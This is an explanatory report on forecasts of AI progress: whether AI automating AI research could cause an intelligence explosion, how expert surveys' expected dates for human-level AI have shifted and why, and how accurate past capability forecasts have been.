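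AI could therefore improve explosively inside AI companies while the world outside them changes slowly. Scott Alexander expects something like this. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten. His median estimates put superhuman AI six years before AI does half of those jobs.

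He also thinks AI might speed up its own adoption. It could do the technical work and staff training that slowed companies when they adopted computers, although it would still face regulation.

The economics blogger Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that AGI or superintelligence is already here and an intelligence explosion has begun, but that the world has changed little beyond a data-centre boom. Most researchers wouldn't accept his description of current AI. If he is right, though, this would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that ability alone doesn't transform society.

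### Reasons to expect a stall

Many researchers think AI needs new methods. In a survey published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That is a strong result about scaling, but not a forecast of a stall. A respondent could expect researchers to find the missing methods next year, or current methods to keep improving for a decade without reaching AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, so the survey, like ESPAI, underrepresents staff from the leading companies. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models appeared only in late 2024, and a respondent might see them as either a continuation of language models or something new.

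Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known critic of current methods. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world works, or enable it to plan by predicting the results of its actions. He favours systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data. He left Meta to build them at his own company, so he also has a stake in the outcome.

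Even if LeCun is right about physical understanding, language models might still automate AI research, most of which happens on computers. They could then help find the methods they lack. His objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that language models will become generally intelligent than to doubt that AI research will accelerate.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because recent progress has depended on increases in computing power that companies can't repeat cheaply. Many of the gains since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. When reinforcement learning was a small part of training, companies could increase it tenfold without greatly raising the total cost. Once it costs as much as all other training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

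Spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy forever. If spending on the largest projects grows 2.5 times a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, a $1 billion project would become a $98 billion one after five years and a $1.5 trillion one after eight. Investors might still pay for one such project if earlier models had earned enough. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than current revenue, pay for most of the companies' spending. If those investors lost confidence, they could stop funding AI while the technology was still improving.

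Chip factories, power stations and data centres also take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* showing that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Internet text is another limit, and Chan and colleagues expect it to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Companies can partly replace it with tasks that computers generate and check. This works well in mathematics and coding but less well in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

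In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon. Based on OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, they estimate that AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than if the earlier trend continued. But their model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute, which rules out an explosion from software alone. The delay shows how much that assumption matters, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

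Conflict could stop the supply of chips much more suddenly. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. A war in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would therefore leave companies with few replacements for years. They could still use the chips they already had. The calculation in the table above assumes no new chips, so progress might even continue to accelerate if the software loop is strong. But if better algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, progress would soon slow.

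### How much AI research does AI do?

AI's role in AI research has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

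At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. Spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but a more expensive model or a generous budget could also raise it.

Anthropic's 26% needs some caution because the company used its own models to rate the work. It also doesn't mean that research became 26% faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, and people spent all their time on the other 74% at their usual speed, the whole would take 74% as long, making research about 35% faster. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. It can also speed up the work that people still lead, but writing code faster won't help much if people are waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

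This helps to explain why Anthropic reported a rapid rise in its research index in September but found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

The type of work matters as well as the amount. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI now often beats people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but does poorly on complex debugging. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of weakness to question the whole idea, arguing that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on tests based on the company's real research problems. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

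Naam's evidence is a useful check on claims about lines of code, because finding out why a large experiment failed is closer to the work that limits progress than writing code is. But a flat score on hard all-or-nothing tasks can hide improvement, as it did in the dispute over emergent abilities. The evidence shows that AI couldn't yet replace OpenAI's researchers, but it doesn't show how much faster they worked with AI's help.

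METR has also tested AI on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had made 82 improvements, which together cut the training time by a factor of 33. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000. The models' contributions were small. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would have bought roughly four such gains. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because most of the human effort went into ideas that failed.

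Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. It may clear those branches very quickly, but after that only a taller robot would help, not more copies of the same one. If AI research works like this, a new model could produce a burst of progress and then little more until the next model arrives.

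Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, AI labour can at most double its speed on that chip. An acceleration driven by such gains would end once AI had made the easy ones, unless AI also learned to find better model designs.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop could already sustain itself, meaning that AI could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations because some people use it for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for full automation.

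Their estimate starts from the fact that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the effective research effort, which means about 15% more research effort for each point.

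They compare this 15% threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Early tests had found no clear productivity gain from AI, but Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

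The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from employees' own estimates. It also refers to human tasks, which are only part of research, so the gain in total research effort would be smaller. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains had come from the same 16-point improvement, they would equal only 2% to 4% per point.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and Anthropic's 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have grown much faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore suggests that the loop was too weak, but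 plausible changes to the inputs could reverse the result.

It is also an average over more than a year. A model that can finish a project alone may add far more to research than one that can complete a line of code, even if each scored the same number of points above its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them wrote that limits on data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fade, but that the evidence for any of these limits wasn't overwhelming.

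Higher revenue could also strengthen the loop. Companies could earn more money from better AI and spend it on chips to train even better AI. This would ease the shortage of computing power, but the effect would be slower because companies would have to build factories and data centres first.

Chan and colleagues published their paper in late September. It has more than 20 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed it in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek press report. Though the paper's tone is urgent, they accept that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, citing Cunningham and colleagues, but argue that newer systems are probably getting close.

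The two papers agree on much of the evidence. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and stress that governments would have little time to react once an explosion began. Cunningham and colleagues give more space to how the feedback loop could weaken. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the existence of a feedback loop doesn't determine how fast anything will grow, because better AI may not help with the particular work holding research back.

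### Changes of position

The evidence of 2026 has changed the argument more than the views of its best-known participants. LeCun repeated his objection in September, when the two other "godfathers" of AI warned of an explosion. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he didn't take part in their paper. Clark's signature on the paper was no surprise, since in May he had already estimated a 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

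The clearest change came from METR, which employs two of the economists behind the September calculation. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR credited AI with most of the company's recent acceleration. This doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, since AI can double the speed of research once without being able to keep increasing it. But METR's finding is much stronger evidence of a real effect than counts of code or employees' estimates of their own productivity.

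Alexander has moved in the other direction since helping to write *AI 2027*. He mostly follows the group's later forecasts, and prefers Eli Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. This is partly because Kokotajlo's view depends on a long argument that scarce computing power won't slow the improvement of algorithms, which Alexander says he can't fully follow. He doesn't claim to know how the loop will behave once AI researchers are plentiful and chips are scarce: "It could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical."

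## How have the expected dates of human-level AI moved?

In December 2024, published AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. In 2016, the date was 2061. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Other groups' forecasts moved less or went back and forth. The researchers' dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded, so the direction of the change is much better established than any particular year.

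### Dates and definitions

The table shows the date by which each group gave an event a 50% chance of happening. The oldest entry is from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The ESPAI dates for HLMI and the latest FAOL date come from Portfolio, and the earlier FAOL dates come from Grace and colleagues.

| Group | Survey date | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
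| Researchers in the 2012–13 survey | 2012–2013 | Machines do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| ESPAI | June–August 2022 | HLMI | about 2060 |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| ESPAI | June–August 2022 | FAOL | 2164 |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |
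| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work only | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", a set of four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", a harder set | October 2032 |

Differences between the surveys may explain why the date in the second row is a decade or two later than in the first. Müller and Bostrom asked about a much less demanding milestone, and many of their respondents came from a conference on AGI. By December 2024, the researchers surveyed by ESPAI gave a date within the range from Müller and Bostrom's survey, even though ESPAI asked about a far more demanding milestone.

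For the 2022 round, Portfolio gives 2059, while Grace and colleagues' comparison with 2023 implies 2060. The one-year difference doesn't matter here. The expected date of human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by about 13 years in fourteen months and by another five over the next fourteen. Over the same two periods, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) came forward by 48 years and then by 18.

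Portfolio also gives the expected wait, which fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed between the two forecasts, so the expected date moved only 19 years earlier.

AI Impacts published the 2042 date in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers had answered. The researchers hadn't yet seen the coding agents that were writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026, so the figure doesn't measure what the same population thought in late 2026.

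### From three answers to a published year

ESPAI gives half of its respondents three probabilities and asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. In the October 2023 round, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

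Her answers cover only 2028, 2043 and 2073. To estimate her probabilities for the years between, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a curve with one number that sets its shape and another that stretches it along the time axis. With a shape of 1.7 and a stretch of 14.5 years, the curve passes almost exactly through Maria's points, giving 9%, 50% and 90%. It also puts the chance at 23% by 2033 and 59% by 2047.

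AI Impacts then takes the average of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose there are only two other respondents, a sceptic and an enthusiast.

| Year | Maria | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9% | 0% | 40% | 16% | 9% |
| 2033 | 23% | 0% | 70% | 31% | 23% |
| 2043 | 50% | 2% | 95% | 49% | 50% |
| 2073 | 90% | 15% | 100% | 68% | 90% |

The average reaches 50% soon after 2043, which becomes the headline year. The average starts above Maria's curve because of the enthusiast and ends below it because of the sceptic. The published curve can therefore be widely spread because people disagree, even if each of them is fairly confident. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for every milestone he plotted, with the median starting below the average and later overtaking it.

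Gamma curves fit some respondents' answers poorly. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed, so the poor fits matter little, at least for the headline dates.

### What the average hides

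The choice of what to average matters more. Averaging the years would not give a useful estimate, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the mean answer for even a 10% chance was more than 500,000 years.

Averaging probabilities avoids this, but it gives very confident answers little influence. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the 1% were 0.1%, a forecast ten times as sceptical, the average would still be about 5%. Some statisticians prefer to multiply the odds and take a root, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. That method doesn't work on ESPAI's data, because many respondents' curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value can push the result to the same extreme.

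Adamczewski chose the median of the probabilities, which gives the same curve whether he takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. But he reported "very low" confidence that this choice was an improvement, and his charts suggest why. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents is close to 0% and another is close to 100%. If 51 out of 100 people are near 0% and 49 are near 100%, the median is near 0%. If two of the 51 move to the other group, the median jumps to near 100%, while the average rises by only about two percentage points.

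His most consequential choice was to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. His results differ greatly from the dates usually quoted for the 2023 survey.

| Probability | HLMI, original method | HLMI and FAOL merged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2103 |

The same survey can give an even-chance date of 2047 or 2073. Almost all of the difference comes from including FAOL, because Adamczewski's methods give nearly the original median years when he analyses each question separately.

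He has two reasons for merging them. The definitions describe nearly the same situation, so a consistent person should give both the same date. People who quote the survey also tend to pick the earlier date. He found 20 academic articles citing the 2023 results, of which seven gave a date for full automation. Six of those reported only the HLMI date, and one reported both.

Merging does stop this selective quotation, but it produces a date for an event that no respondent considered. The FAOL questions also lack the HLMI questions' condition that science continues undisrupted, and they follow a series of questions about particular occupations. It seems better to publish both dates and say plainly that they conflict. Adamczewski's other recommendation, to show the range of opinion, doesn't have this drawback. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter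 gave it a chance above 60%.

### A year or a probability

ESPAI's other respondents get three dates and estimate the probability for each. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that each person is randomly assigned one version and keeps it throughout. Any large difference between the two halves should therefore come from the wording rather than the people.

| Event | Median answer when naming a year | Median answer when naming a probability |
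|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 50% within 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

The wording of the question moves the 50% date for HLMI by two decades, slightly more than the published date has moved since 2016. The fitted curves show a similar gap.

The effect also appears for nearer, more concrete events. When people estimated the chance that machines would be able to replace a shop salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

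It isn't clear why this happens. One possible reason is that respondents can give a probability of zero, but naming a year requires them to imagine the event happening at some point. The median probability given for FAOL within ten years was zero. Respondents might also take the dates offered as a guide to what range is sensible, and these differ slightly: 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL.

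Portfolio reports that it is also unclear why the HLMI and FAOL dates are so far apart in the 2024 round. The series of occupations before the FAOL question may be part of the reason. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons and AI researchers, and then has to consider *every* occupation, may look for the one job that machines will never manage. "Every task" in the HLMI question is logically just as demanding, but it may bring to mind a generally capable machine instead of a list of hard cases. The gap has narrowed from about 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

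These problems cast much more doubt on the dates than on the trend. Grace notes that the questions have stayed almost identical across rounds, so a bias that makes every date too early or too late should largely cancel out when rounds are compared. The HLMI and FAOL dates also both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

The shift appears even in the raw survey answers, before any fitting or averaging. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the median waits for full automation of labor (FAOL) that respondents gave in 2016, and Adamczewski lists those from 2023.

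| Probability of FAOL | Median wait in 2016 | Median wait in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 100 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 200 years | 100 years |

The even-chance answer moved from about 2116 to 2093. The sceptical end moved most, with the 90% answer coming forward by almost a century.

Grace treats the forecasts as rough estimates. She argues that they are worth collecting because any AI policy already rests on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify planning around 2042.

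### Why the researchers moved

ESPAI has no question about why forecasts have changed since earlier rounds, so any explanation has to rely on timing. The timing is unusually suggestive for the largest shift. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next round took place in October 2023, after what Grace called "an eventful fourteen months" in which GPT-4 also came out.

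Including more publication venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain the shift, since respondents from the two original venues held very similar views to the full sample.

It is less obvious why ChatGPT had this effect on specialists. GPT-3, released in 2020, had already shown much of what large language models could do, yet the date specialists forecast in 2022 was nearly the same as in 2016. Perhaps many researchers had not used such a model for their own work until ChatGPT made it easy. Or they may have been reacting to the investment that followed, since more money for chips and staff could bring HLMI closer even if they had learned nothing new from the technology.

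The arrival of reasoning models may explain the five-year shift between October 2023 and December 2024, though this explanation is weaker. OpenAI released o1 three months before the December survey, and the Epoch Capabilities Index had begun to rise faster that year. But a five-year change is small compared with the effects of question wording, and steady improvement in models might have produced it without any single event.

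The expected date has now moved earlier in three rounds in a row, though only slightly in 2022. A careful forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year already has reason to name it now, so she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. Repeated movement in one direction can therefore be a sign that people are reacting too slowly, but a few surprises in a row would produce the same pattern. ESPAI can't distinguish between these explanations because different people answer each time.

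### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later between August 2025 and July 2026. On 26 July 2026, the median was August 2028, with about 1,800 people taking part.

That question is about when a single system will pass a certain kind of Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. These tests have little to do with replacing workers. The harder question, about the "first general AI system", also requires the system to pass a tougher Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. Its median forecast was October 2032.

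The Metaculus date can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance each year that a system will pass all four tests. The chance that none has done so is 70% after one year and 49% after two, so her median is always about two years away. If a year passes and nothing happens, her date moves a year later, although her opinion hasn't changed. Forecasts of events that people think are close are especially prone to this drift.

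The Metaculus date also depends on whether anyone will run the four tests. The contest on which the Turing test is modelled no longer runs, and AI companies have little reason to train a flagship model on a video game from 1984. A forecaster who thinks current systems could pass all four tests might still enter a later date because she doubts that anyone will arrange them. The movement on Metaculus is therefore weak evidence against the researchers' shift, and August 2028 is not the crowd's date for human-level AI.

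GPT-5, released in August 2025, may have helped push forecasts later, since people who had expected a leap saw a model close to the existing trend. AI progress was faster in 2026, but the median forecast in July was still later than it had been the previous summer.

### The AI Futures Project

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They are a handful of named people who publish their models, so their revisions are easier to interpret than a change in a crowd's forecast, but they represent only their own views.

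Their dates refer to several events. One is an automated coder, an AI that can take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Another is superintelligence, which comes later because a company still has to automate the rest of AI research and then make a great deal of progress. Newspapers in October 2026 were still repeating 2034 as the group's forecast, but that was its date for superintelligence before it shifted its forecasts to earlier dates. It isn't comparable with ESPAI's 2042 or LEAP's 2050, which are forecasts of other events.

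The faster growth of METR's time horizon is a likely reason for the change in 2026. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimated that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, down from METR's original estimate of seven months.

Going from an 80% horizon of 3 hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 5.8 doublings. That would take nearly three and a half years at seven months per doubling, but just over two years at 4.25 months. A forecaster who relied on this trend alone and switched to the faster rate would bring her date forward by about 16 months without changing her mind about what AI must be able to do. The group's models contain much more than this one trend.

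### LEAP's date for AGI

In LEAP's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with what such professionals could do in 2025, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

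Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the even-chance date without that assumption is later. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Their answers therefore imply an even chance of AGI by around 2057. This is approximate, because the medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one panellist.

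LEAP's experts gave a later date than ESPAI's researchers had sixteen months before, even though LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than a person. Other differences between the surveys could explain the later date, so it doesn't show that experts had become more sceptical. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, and its definition requires AI to match the best tenth of workers in every profession. Most of the panel must also agree that AGI has been reached, which might take years after the capability exists.

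### Changes in LEAP's impact ratings

Despite its title, the Institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports change over time only in forecasts of AI's impact. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, panellists divided 100% of probability among the levels of a scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Each level describes how important AI might be by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

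A panellist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by her probabilities. Someone who gives levels 7 and 9 a 50% probability each has an expected level of 8. The table shows the average expected level among panellists who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
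| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Unlike ESPAI, this comparison follows the same people, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. The rise was modest. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The shift is clearer in which outcome each group considered most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 by the spring of 2026. They still expected slightly less impact than the experts, but had closed about half of the gap.

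A higher rating for 2040 could mean that panellists expected powerful AI sooner, giving it more time to change society, or that they expected the same AI at the same date to matter more. Coding agents improved greatly between the two surveys and became part of ordinary work at many companies, which might have led panellists to either view. METR's striking result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos is a less likely cause, because METR published it on 8 May, only three days before the survey closed.

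### The latest survey

The Cybernews survey of October 2026 is more recent than any of these, but much smaller. Besides the 22.3% of respondents who thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech. In total, 46.6% put it no later than 2028 and 66% no later than 2031, so the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031.

That is more than a decade earlier than ESPAI's date for HLMI. The Cybernews definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks and sets no condition on cost, which could explain much of the difference. Some of it may reflect two years of progress, but Cybernews hasn't asked the same question before. AI Impacts lists no ESPAI round after December 2024, so the longest series has no data from the period when AI began to do a large share of AI research.

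## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Over the past few years, most forecasters expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts, and both groups were furthest off in mathematics. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, named dates that were too early. So far, accuracy over a year or two has been a poor guide to whose date for human-level AI to trust.

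### Early predictions

The researchers who named the field in the 1950s were the first to expect too much of it. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt, quotes their funding proposal for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. They expected ten men to make "a significant advance" within two months in areas such as machine language use and self-improvement.

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third of the predictions placed its arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and newer predictions closely resembled ones that had already failed.

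That is a reason to distrust any forecast of about 20 years, including the 18-year wait for human-level AI in ESPAI's December 2024 round. But the wait that ESPAI's respondents expect has shrunk much faster than the passage of time alone would explain.

Narrower predictions can be checked sooner. In 2016, ESPAI's respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events after the release of ChatGPT and judged them "just right" overall. Games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers had expected, and language and programming more quickly, so the errors partly cancelled out. The milestone forecasts from the 2022 round were less accurate, although those respondents had seen six more years of progress.

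Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes for forecasting AI progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Together, these errors suggest that forecasters underestimated how much each unit of computing power would improve AI capabilities. The author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

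### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

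By the second half of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
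| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A single surprise at 2.3% would prove little, because events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. But all four results surprised both groups in the same direction. The results aren't independent, though, because the same general advance in language models lay behind all of them, so the table shows something closer to one large error than to four.

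Experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. This was because experts had also been more optimistic about climate technology, where optimism made forecasts less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. AI experts may have been closer on AI because they understood it better, or because specialists tend to expect a lot of their own field, and four related results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

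Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. A forecast of "no change" would have been very inaccurate for AI test scores. Still, a simple extension of the trend did as well in this tournament as the combined judgement of 169 selected forecasters, which is relevant to anyone predicting a break from a trend.

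### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey with a much shorter horizon. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. They expected unusually fast progress, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

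| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
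| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Three rows have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The timing makes the FrontierMath forecast less impressive than it looks. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards knew about o3's result and gave much higher forecasts.

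The RE-Bench result may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which weren't tested, might have scored higher.

On Cybench, some respondents expected the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate from its earlier trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests invites scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents expected companies to train specifically for it, and many assumed scores would soon approach the ceiling. The median respondent expected a single system to solve 88% of the problems, but all the models Epoch AI has run have solved only 87% between them.

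Respondents' least accurate forecast was for revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, because OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, so even starting from the correct figure, they would have forecast no more than about $19.2 billion. Revenue actually rose about 4.8 times. The same respondents expected public concern about AI to grow more than it did, so they were not too cautious about everything.

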